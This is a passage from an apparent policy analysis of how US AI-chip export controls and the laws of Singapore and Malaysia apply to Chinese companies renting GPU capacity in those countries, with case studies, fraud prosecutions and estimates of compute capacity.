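The test works well for a Singapore company with a large, well-known parent in Shenzhen, but it is harder to apply when the ownership is less clear. BIS uses the terms "headquartered in" and "ultimate parent company" in the 2023 rule and the May 2026 guidance, but the guidance does not explain how to identify a company's headquarters or ultimate parent.

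#### A company that moved from China to Singapore

Suppose a start-up founded in Shanghai sets up a holding company in Singapore and its chief executive moves there, but most of its engineers stay in Shanghai. Registering in Singapore does not by itself take the company outside the test, which depends on where it is headquartered. It is unclear whether that means where the board meets, where the senior managers work or where most of the staff are. If the top managers actually run the company from Singapore and no Chinese company owns it, the wording seems to favour the start-up.

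If the founder still lives in Shanghai and owns every share, that does not obviously change the answer, because an individual is not a parent company. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, which would at least identify the founder. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes further in the remote access rule, telling chip exporters and data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries, which is broader than the headquarters test. An exporter may therefore have to identify the founder even if the founder's ownership does not create a licence requirement.

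Since November 2026, the start-up has needed a licence to import advanced chips into Singapore wherever its headquarters are, unless it is American-owned. The location of its headquarters still matters if it buys chips in Japan. It also matters for renting, because only computing power supplied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country counts towards the threshold.

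#### A joint venture

If a Chinese company owns 51% of a data-centre business in Kuala Lumpur and appoints its management, it is presumably the ultimate parent. If it and a Malaysian partner own 50% each, there may be no single parent. One could argue that the venture has two parents and that one Chinese parent is enough, or that it has none because neither partner controls it. The phrase "ultimate parent company" fits either reading, so a cautious seller would ask BIS or apply for a licence.

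The Affiliates Rule would settle the question if it were in force and the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, because it applies at 50% ownership or more. Whatever the ownership split, the sale needs a licence if the venture buys the servers and then hands them over to its Chinese partner, because that makes the partner an end user.

#### A minority Chinese shareholder

A Chinese investor that owns 20% of a Malaysian cloud operator is not its parent in any ordinary sense. The headquarters test does not apply, and neither would the Affiliates Rule unless other listed companies together held at least another 30%. A 20% shareholder can still have a veto over the budget, special voting rights, or a contract to use most of the operator's chips. The veto and voting rights may amount to control, so they belong in the due diligence that BIS now expects. The contract gives the investor no ownership,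 but it may provide more computing power than the shares do, and before November 2026 neither ownership test covered it.

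## What Singapore and Malaysia restrict

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have a law that stops a locally registered company, even a Chinese-owned one, from renting GPUs or using hosted AI models from an American cloud provider. Both countries restrict exports of sensitive goods and technology and regulate data protection and cybersecurity, but these rules do not depend on the nationality of a cloud customer or its parent company.

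On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, discussed Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, after allegations that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said that if the firm had bought GPUs for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

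According to Asia Times, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. The *Journal* similarly found no apparent breach of any law. A minister's remark and a newspaper's reading of the law are weaker evidence than a court ruling, but both are consistent with the wording of the statutes.

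### Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act

Singapore's main export-control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, which Singapore Customs administers. The government keeps a list of military goods and of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian items with military uses. The Act can require a permit for:

- exporting listed goods from Singapore;
- moving them through Singapore on the way to another country, either by transferring them between ships or aircraft (transhipment) or by leaving them on board (transit);
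- sending listed technology or software abroad electronically, which officials call intangible transfer of technology;
- brokering, which means arranging a deal that moves goods from one foreign country to another.

A catch-all provision covers items not on the list when someone knows or has reason to suspect that they are meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them.

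Singapore bases its list on the multilateral control regimes, in which groups of countries agree on what to control. The United States created the code 3A090 for AI chips on its own, so a chip's American classification does not determine whether Singapore controls it. An AI server may still be on Singapore's list for another reason, such as its speed in high-precision arithmetic or its encryption features, so a Singapore company may need a permit to ship one abroad.

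For a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore, the Act works out roughly as follows:

| What the subsidiary does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Rents GPUs in a Singapore data centre | No permit for the rental, because no goods leave |
| Rents GPUs in Johor | No permit, unless it uploads listed technology or software |
| Sends requests to an American hosted model | No permit, unless the requests contain listed technology or software |
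| Forwards the model's answers to Shanghai | No permit, unless the answers contain listed technology or software |
| Ships a server from Singapore to Shanghai | Permit needed if the server is a listed item |
| Arranges a sale of servers from Taiwan to Malaysia | Permit may be needed if the brokering rules cover the servers |

The catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction can change any of these answers where goods or technology move. The answers do not depend on who owns the company. A wholly Singaporean-owned engineering firm that pasted a listed missile-component design into an American chatbot would have the same problem as a Chinese-owned one.

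The Act's rules on intangible transfer come closest to controlling remote access. They can apply to someone who makes listed technology available on a server to a person abroad, even if nobody ships a disk or a document. But like the EAR's rules on releases, they protect information that an ordinary chip rental does not disclose. Singapore could amend the Act to cover computing power, but that would be a new kind of control rather than another entry on the list.

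### Singapore's position on American export controls

Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and the controls it has adopted from the multilateral regimes, but it does not treat another country's unilateral controls as Singapore law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Canberra on 24 November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

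Singapore prosecutors cannot charge a company merely for breaking the EAR. They need an offence under Singapore law, such as fraud, and a company charged with fraud cannot defend itself by pointing out that the underlying restriction is American.

Singapore has sometimes gone beyond UN measures. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it restricted exports to Russia, including electronics and computers. Its refusal to enforce American chip controls is therefore a policy choice, and it could restrict cloud services to Chinese companies.

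Singapore Customs also cannot inspect chips that never enter the country, such as those in a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Johor. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics cited in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). It is not entirely clear whether the 1% refers to all of Nvidia's chips or to those it bills to Singapore. The prime minister's explanation, which fits either reading, is that suppliers send the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore straight to their final destinations, without bringing them into the country. The brokering rules are the part of the Act most likely to apply to such sales, and they depend on the type of goods and their suspected use.

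### The Singapore server case

Singapore's best-known prosecution over AI servers uses fraud law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men, the Singaporeans Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun and the Chinese national Li Ming, with making false representations to obtain advanced AI chips. They allegedly lied about the end user of servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

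In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Woon and Wei. In July they brought more fraud and money-laundering charges against Lim and Woon and announced similar ones against Wei. Li faced new charges of fraud and fraudulent trading. Prosecutors also charged four companies, and the authorities have seized S$56 million in assets (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Preliminary investigations indicated that Dell and Super Micro servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia.

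On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, company director Shi Bingzhe, in connection with 917 servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) says the charges involve both money laundering and fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says they accuse him of consenting to money laundering by two companies where he was a key officer. The first four defendants had not entered pleas at the start of July, and the November reports mention no verdicts. After 21 months, the prosecution's theory has not yet been tested at trial.

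Fraud by false representation is a crime under Singapore's Penal Code whatever the goods are, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendants dishonestly misled the sellers, but not that the servers were strategic goods or that they reached China.

American law still matters indirectly, because US export controls are a large part of why server vendors ask buyers to name an end user. If a buyer lies, Singapore can punish the lie without enforcing the American rule behind the question. A Chinese-owned company that openly rents GPUs from a Singapore operator has made no such false statement, so the case is not a precedent against renting.

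This offence may now become more relevant to data-centre operators, because the remote access rule gives chip suppliers a reason to ask them about their future customers as well as where the servers will go. An operator that dishonestly told its supplier it had no large Chinese customers might be committing the offence, even though serving those customers is not itself a crime in Singapore. No Singapore court seems to have considered this yet.

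Singapore's police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed and several others in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases and related offences. Tham reports that BIS officials did their own on-site check at Megaspeed that June, with Singapore's help. The Singapore authorities gave Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to the country. The prime minister said there was no basis to prosecute her further. As of late November 2026, Singapore was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken any local laws. The company denies circumventing US export controls.

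### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act and the 2025 chip permit

Malaysia's counterpart to the Singapore law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, likewise controls the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of listed items, including technology. It also covers unlisted items that could support weapons of mass destruction. The Act regulates trade across borders, so a company that rents out chips inside Malaysia is not exporting them.

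On 14 July 2025, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a strategic trade permit for the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. It also reminded companies that the existing catch-all requires anyone who plans to move an unlisted item out of or through Malaysia to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse it or use it for a restricted activity.

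| Movement or use of an H100 | Does the July 2025 measure apply? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships it from Taiwan to Johor for use there | No, because this is an import |
| A carrier takes it through a Malaysian port on the way elsewhere | Yes |
| An operator in Johor sends it to Shanghai | Yes |
| An operator in Johor sends it to Singapore | Yes, because the measure covers exports to any country |
| An operator in Johor sells it to another Malaysian company | No |
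| A company in Shanghai rents it over a network | No |
| Visiting engineers use it in Johor and fly home with the trained model | No, because the chip stays in Malaysia |

The measure does very little about renting because of the last two rows. Malaysia introduced it a month after the *Wall Street Journal* described the engineers with their hard drives, but the same trip still would not need a chip permit. The files on the drives could be restricted only if they contained listed software or technology, which ordinary training data and model weights normally do not.

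The announcement also left the permit's scope and legal basis unclear. MITI said the permit applied to all exports of these chips, but linked it to a catch-all provision that depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. It said it was still considering adding the chips to the strategic items list, which would have given the permit a firmer basis. A cautious exporter would apply for a permit even without suspecting the buyer.

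The other difficulty is that "US origin" is ambiguous. Under ordinary customs rules, a chip's origin can depend on where it was made, and the H100's silicon is made in Taiwan. A narrow customs reading would therefore exclude many of the chips that concern US officials. MITI presumably meant chips subject to American export controls, since those were the chips it set out to cover.

Malaysia is considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips. Johari wants anyone applying to build a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they will bring in. In November 2026 he said Malaysia had to ensure that companies imported US-restricted chips for domestic use and not for re-export.

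Counting GPUs would help inspectors notice missing servers, but they would not know who was renting the rest unless the law also required operators to report their customers. It is also unclear whether "domestic use" covers a machine in Johor used by someone in Shanghai. Johari's remark about Speedmatrix suggests that he regarded an operator's use of GPUs in its own Malaysian data centre as domestic, but he was not giving a legal definition.

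### The export-control clauses in the US–Malaysia trade agreement

The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Most of it concerns tariffs and market access, but one chapter covers economic and national security. There, Malaysia commits to cooperate with the United States in regulating trade in sensitive technology, to align with American unilateral export controls, and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not "backfill" or undermine those controls. Backfilling means supplying a customer with what US controls stop American companies from selling. The agreement also provides for cooperation on restricting Malaysians' dealings with companies on the Entity List and the US Treasury's main sanctions list.

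These promises go well beyond the July 2025 permit and depart sharply from Malaysia's usual position. Its ministers have often said that the country recognises only UN sanctions.

It is debatable whether they cover GPU rental. When the governments signed the agreement, US controls did not restrict ordinary rentals to Chinese companies, so aligning with those controls would not have required Malaysia to restrict them. If the promise to align also covers later American controls, it could now include the remote access rule. The language about undermining controls is looser, and an American negotiator could argue that renting thousands of H100s to a Chinese AI developer undermined the controls even before November 2026. Malaysia could reply that such rentals did not undermine the controls because the controls allowed them.

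The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures, unless they agree on another date. It is unclear whether they have given this notice. Malaysia made its concessions largely to limit President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. The agreement became less attractive to Malaysia in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them.

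Even if the agreement is in force, it does not directly bind a data-centre operator in Johor, because treaties become domestic law in Malaysia only through legislation. A clause about aligning with US controls could lead Malaysia to pass a law against certain rentals, but a prosecutor could not charge anyone under the clause itself. In Reuters' accounts of his remarks on 12 and 18 November, Johari does not cite the agreement as a reason for companies to comply with American rules.

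### Whether operators must identify their customers

A government could indirectly restrict Chinese companies' use of cloud services by requiring operators to check who their customers are. Anti-money-laundering rules in both countries already require banks to identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, but cloud and data-centre operators have no general duty to do so.

The rules that do apply to them have other purposes:

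| Country | Law or guidance | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Collection, protection and overseas transfer of personal data |
| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act 2018, amended in 2024 | Security of critical systems, extended by the amendments to major cloud and data-centre providers |
| Singapore | Model AI governance frameworks | Voluntary guidance on developing and using AI |
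| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | A light form of licensing that covers cloud providers with a local presence |
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Act 2010, amended in 2024 | Handling, security and overseas transfer of personal data |
| Malaysia | Cyber Security Act 2024 | Critical infrastructure, and licences for some cybersecurity services |
| Malaysia | National AI guidelines of 2024 | Voluntary guidance on responsible AI |

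None of these appears to require operators to screen customers by nationality or by where their parent company is headquartered. Approvals for new data centres have focused mostly on electricity, water and economic benefits. Malaysia has been preparing a general AI law since 2025, but its stated aim is to manage the risks of AI systems rather than to decide who may rent a server.

The data-protection laws can still affect how a company uses an American service. If a Singapore subsidiary sends its customers' names and medical histories to a hosted model in the United States, it must ensure that the recipient protects the data to a standard comparable with Singapore's. Malaysia has a similar requirement for overseas transfers. Both requirements concern how the data is handled, so a subsidiary of Alibaba and a subsidiary of Unilever face the same test. Some industries have further rules. Singapore's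 financial regulator, for example, expects banks to manage the risks of outsourcing to cloud providers, which could prevent a bank from using a particular service.

UN sanctions require operators in both countries to avoid providing prohibited services to people and organisations the UN has sanctioned, such as those involved in North Korea's weapons programmes. In practice this means checking customers' names against a list. It doesn't involve tracing every customer's parent company to see whether it is in China.

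An operator may find it difficult to trace who owns a customer. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia generally have to report the people who ultimately control them, but the government registers of that information are not open to the public. The operator therefore has to rely on documents from the customer, commercial databases and its own enquiries. This difficulty matters more now that the remote access rule has made a customer's ultimate parent relevant under US law.

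### Why both governments left cloud services open

The simplest explanation is that the United States had left them open too. Before November 2026, a Singaporean or Malaysian ban on renting chips to Chinese companies would have been stricter than American law, and local operators would have lost business.

Singapore also has a commercial interest in staying acceptable to both the United States and China. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind opening applied AI labs there while Chinese companies such as Tencent expanded their investment. The prime minister has called the country's reputation for being stable, predictable and trusted one of its main assets. A rule that restricted cloud access by nationality would damage that reputation with Chinese companies and take customers away from American providers in Singapore.

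Other governments can limit this neutrality. Manus AI, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, agreed to sell itself to Meta, but in April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal. Chinese regulators did not treat the Singapore registration as decisive, and neither does BIS when it applies its headquarters test.

Data centres are a larger part of Malaysia's economic plans. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2%, or RM123.5 billion, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. The government therefore has reasons to avoid offending either Washington or Beijing. Before the US rule, the easiest way to do that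 was not to restrict cloud services.

Neither government seems to have published a detailed argument for allowing Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, so these motives are partly inferred from what ministers say about trade and investment. Regulators may also have given the question little attention. Malaysia was still working out how to collect basic information about GPUs in November 2026, so officials probably lacked complete information about who was renting them.

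### Official responses to the November 2026 US rule

BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November. Singapore's digital and trade ministries responded the next morning that they were studying it and talking to affected companies and US authorities. They said they were exploring how to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Access is a concern for locally owned companies because the rule exempts American-owned companies, subject to reporting requirements, but not them. The ministries mentioned the exemption in their statement, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), and did not publicly object to it.

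In Manila on 17 November, the prime minister said he expected some effect on the trade in chips that companies book through Singapore, but thought the country could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use. He offered to help with American checks in Singapore if the US raised concerns. The same day, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US agency BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

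A week later the prime minister described a plan to share information and set up a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". This would let Singapore help without adopting American controls as its own law. He also said that Singapore did not have full information on where the chips ended up, and that the US had not provided everything Singapore requested for its Megaspeed investigation. It is still unclear how far the mechanism will extend to cloud customers. An inspector can count servers in a data hall, but would need the operator's contracts and logs to check who uses them, which raises harder questions about confidentiality.

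Malaysia's government told companies more directly to comply. On 18 November Johari said that data-centre operators should follow the US rules and that the rules would give investors "clear direction". He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data-centre services for third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the details. Johari said Malaysia had not received evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" them.

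The government's position on Speedmatrix also changed quickly. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate the company, but by 18 November Malaysia was investigating it. On 23 November the US moved to put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on the Entity List. MITI responded that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. MITI also corrected the BIS list, which had placed three of the companies in Malaysia. One of the three, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary with no data-centre business in Malaysia, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

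The Malaysian advice is broader than the Entity List in one respect, because it covers services as well as items. However, Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry as only "advising" operators, and the reported wording includes no penalty for ignoring the advice. Operators would still have commercial reasons to comply, since BIS could add them to the Entity List too. The advice names seven companies and does not extend to other Chinese-owned customers.

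## How Chinese companies rent computing power in the region

In March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was preparing to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia without buying them. Aolani, a Malaysian cloud operator, was to supply the computing power from 500 rack-sized systems with 72 chips each. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) values the project at more than $2.5 billion and reports that Nvidia had no objection to it.

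### From the customer's order to the trained model

Aolani previously had about $100 million of hardware, so the ByteDance project was some 25 times larger than its existing business. An operator that small could hardly have bought the servers before finding a customer, so ByteDance's commitment presumably came first and helped Aolani raise the money. The terms are not public, but they may resemble the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan describes.

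American investors and banks also help finance the data centres that Chinese companies use. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, helped establish Bridge Data Centres in 2017, and Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. In 2025 Bridge raised about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. These details come from *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* analysis. By the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had legally put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that have Chinese relationships and build, supply or run data centres in the region.

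According to the same analysis, Alibaba was both the main customer and the financial backer of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now under investigation.

News reports often call a Chinese company a "tenant" of a data centre, a term that doesn't specify who owns the chips. KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* describes ByteDance as a major tenant of Bridge and of DayOne, a data-centre company that began as the overseas arm of China's GDS. The arrangement is colocation if ByteDance installs its own advanced chips, in which case they need a licence, and GPU rental if a separate operator owns them. ByteDance may also keep ordinary servers there to run TikTok.

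The operator orders the servers from Nvidia or a server vendor. Nvidia told Wccftech that its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives any products (*NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*). Nvidia also said that the export rules, by design, "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". By early November 2026, it had begun asking overseas partners for a customer base that was at least 51% non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

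Once the servers are running, the customer has to get its training data to them. It can send the data over a network, but a petabyte takes about nine days over a 10-gigabit line running at full speed. This may be one reason the four engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 carried hard drives.

Getting the model out is easier. A model with 700 billion weights, at one byte each, is a 700-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. The developer can then run the model in China on chips from Huawei or another local supplier. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, described the process to Asia Times as exporting data, training a model abroad and importing the model back.

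Chinese law bars private data from leaving the country, so companies must do any training on Chinese users' data at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists small allocations, queues, cross-border delays and less freedom to customise the system as practical drawbacks of renting. A customer that reserves a whole cluster for years avoids most of the queuing and can probably negotiate over the design.

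### The reported deals

A November 2025 *Financial Times* report on Alibaba and ByteDance is the broadest account of Chinese companies training models in Singapore and Malaysia. Its sources, who TechSpot says had direct knowledge of the deployments, said the two companies were training their latest language models, Qwen and Doubao, at least partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and leasing the capacity from non-Chinese owners. Singapore-based operators said demand had grown since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Summaries of the report give no chip counts.

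Numbers are available for other cases, and the last column of the table gives them in H100-equivalents, based on the research group Epoch AI's rating of one B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

| Customer | Place | Date | Chips reported | Value reported | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani | Malaysia | March 2026 | 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion | 90,000 |
| Unnamed company that sent four engineers | Malaysia | June 2025 | About 300 servers | Not given | 2,400, if each server held eight H100s |
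| Tencent | Japan | December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | 37,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | Not given | 5,750, if all were B200s |

The first sum is the value of the build-out and the second is the size of Tencent's contract, so the two are not comparable. The ByteDance figures describe a planned deployment, and it is unclear how many of the chips Aolani had installed before the US rule changed in November.

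Chinese companies also rented computing power in Japan and Indonesia, so they did not depend on Singapore and Malaysia. But one Malaysian contract was more than twice the size of Tencent's in Japan and about 16 times the size of INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia.

The *New York Times* found that companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, or about a third. This is evidence that the named deals are part of a wider business, but it does not show that Chinese companies rent a third of the region's AI chips. The count treats a data centre with one small Chinese customer the same as one that ByteDance fills, and a company with a Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese customers.

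Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, goes further, claiming that Chinese firms dominate the regional market for rented computing power. That is plausible for large clusters offered to outside customers, though the published data is too limited to estimate the firms' percentage share.

### What is known about Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Most of the named deals involve Asian operators. The evidence about the big American clouds in Singapore and Malaysia is much weaker, except for Oracle.

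| Provider | What has been reported | Named Chinese customer for advanced chips in Singapore or Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Rented Nvidia chips to ByteDance in the United States; a shared cluster in Johor | ByteDance |
| Microsoft | Offered A100 and H100 servers outside China to Chinese companies | None found |
| Google | Offered Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies | None found |
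| Amazon | Would not disclose the Chinese share of its computing power | None found |

In 2024, Osawa and Holmes found in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. These data centres were particularly in the United States, according to heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft*, also from 2024. The reports show that both companies were willing to sell to Chinese customers, but not that they had any in Singapore or Malaysia.

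Oracle's relationship with ByteDance was also first reported in the United States. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* relays a report that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle there, and that China Telecom had sought a similar arrangement with other providers. The main evidence for Johor is the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power. It includes a ByteDance–Oracle cluster, which ChinaTalk calls the biggest variable in its count of remotely accessed chips. If the cluster's size is near the top of the plausible range, Oracle, an American company, may be the largest single supplier of rented computing power to a Chinese company in Malaysia.

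The other three providers may also have such customers, even though their entries are blank. ChinaTalk asked all four what percentage of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, and reports that large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those three providers clearly have capacity in the region and potential Chinese customers, but there is no public evidence of contracts between them.

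### How much ByteDance could train in Malaysia

The Aolani contract is specific enough to convert into the units that BIS uses. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Aolani installs all 36,000 chips, and ByteDance has them to itself.
- A B200 is worth 2.5 H100s, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832.
- The chips do useful training work for 80% of the hours in a day.
- They achieve the same fraction of their peak speed as the chips in the comparison below. This is optimistic, because a larger cluster usually loses more time to communication between chips.

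The aggregate TPP is then

36,000 × 2.5 × 15,832 ≈ 1.42 billion

This is nearly 120 times the 12 million TPP threshold for the remote access rule, and more than the AI Diffusion Rule would normally have let all of Malaysia import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the rule would have capped each country in its middle tier, including Malaysia, at 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Countries that aligned with US chip controls could have had up to twice as much. The ByteDance cluster would have used 90% of even the doubled cap, although projects by approved American cloud companies could have gone ahead outside it.

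For training capacity, a convenient yardstick is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. DeepSeek said that the training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic. The Malaysian cluster would provide

90,000 × 24 × 0.8 ≈ 1.73 million H100-hours a day

and could repeat that run in about 1.6 days. ChinaTalk's demand-side version of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suspects that Chinese labs understate their computing power and multiplies DeepSeek's figure by 1.5, which would make it 2.4 days. DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap to train, so the largest current models would take far longer. It is also only the final run, and a developer spends a lot of computing power on experiments before that.

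Over a full year, the cluster could supply about 630 million H100-hours, more than twice the 298 million that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese developers' training runs in a year. The estimate may be too low, or ByteDance may want much of the cluster for inference, which is answering users' requests with a finished model. Both could be true, and rented chips should not all be counted as training chips.

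Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. On the assumptions above, those chips could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about 25 days, or 38 with ChinaTalk's adjustment, so Tan's description fits the very largest models better than new models in general.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, which adds up four sources of supply:

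| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Based on the central estimates, remote access provides about 36% of Chinese companies' computing power, more than any other source. If the other three sources stay at their central estimates, remote access's share is about 25% using its low estimate and about 50% using its high estimate.

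ChinaTalk's analyst estimated the remote figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs were known or suspected clusters, including projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. The analyst then applied a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. The multiplier is largely a guess, so the range depends as much on the analyst's judgement as on data. Southeast Asia contributes the most, but the published totals do not list Singapore and Malaysia separately.

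A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently and starting from demand, also estimated the total at 2.8 million. The analyst estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its known uses, then assumed that only 20% of the whole stock is working at any moment. The matching totals are weaker confirmation than they appear because the second estimate depends heavily on that assumption. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method also does not show how much of the total is rented.

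*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals reported in the press. For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. King then subtracts what the leading American AI labs use, which leaves 11 million, and sorts the smaller buyers more closely, which leaves 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only by renting every remaining chip, so it is only an upper limit. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

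Chinese companies were probably renting about 0.6 to 1 million H100-equivalents worldwide by spring 2026, with a real chance of more. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on many of the same news reports. They may also count some capacity that operators had announced but not yet switched on. They predate the rush to reserve overseas capacity that AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported in November.

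How much rented chips add to China's computing power, in percentage terms, depends on which chips are counted as already there. King says a million H100-equivalents would increase it by at least 80%, which implies that China has no more than about 1.25 million now. That is close to the total without smuggled chips. Against ChinaTalk's figure of about 1.8 million for chips inside China, the increase would be about 56%.

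ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay when data travels a long distance. This argument is not very convincing, because chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building during training, and a customer in Shanghai only needs to send instructions and check on progress. ChinaTalk's view also conflicts with the *Financial Times* report on Alibaba and ByteDance. China's ban on sending private data abroad is a better-documented obstacle.

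### Megaspeed and the line between rental and diversion

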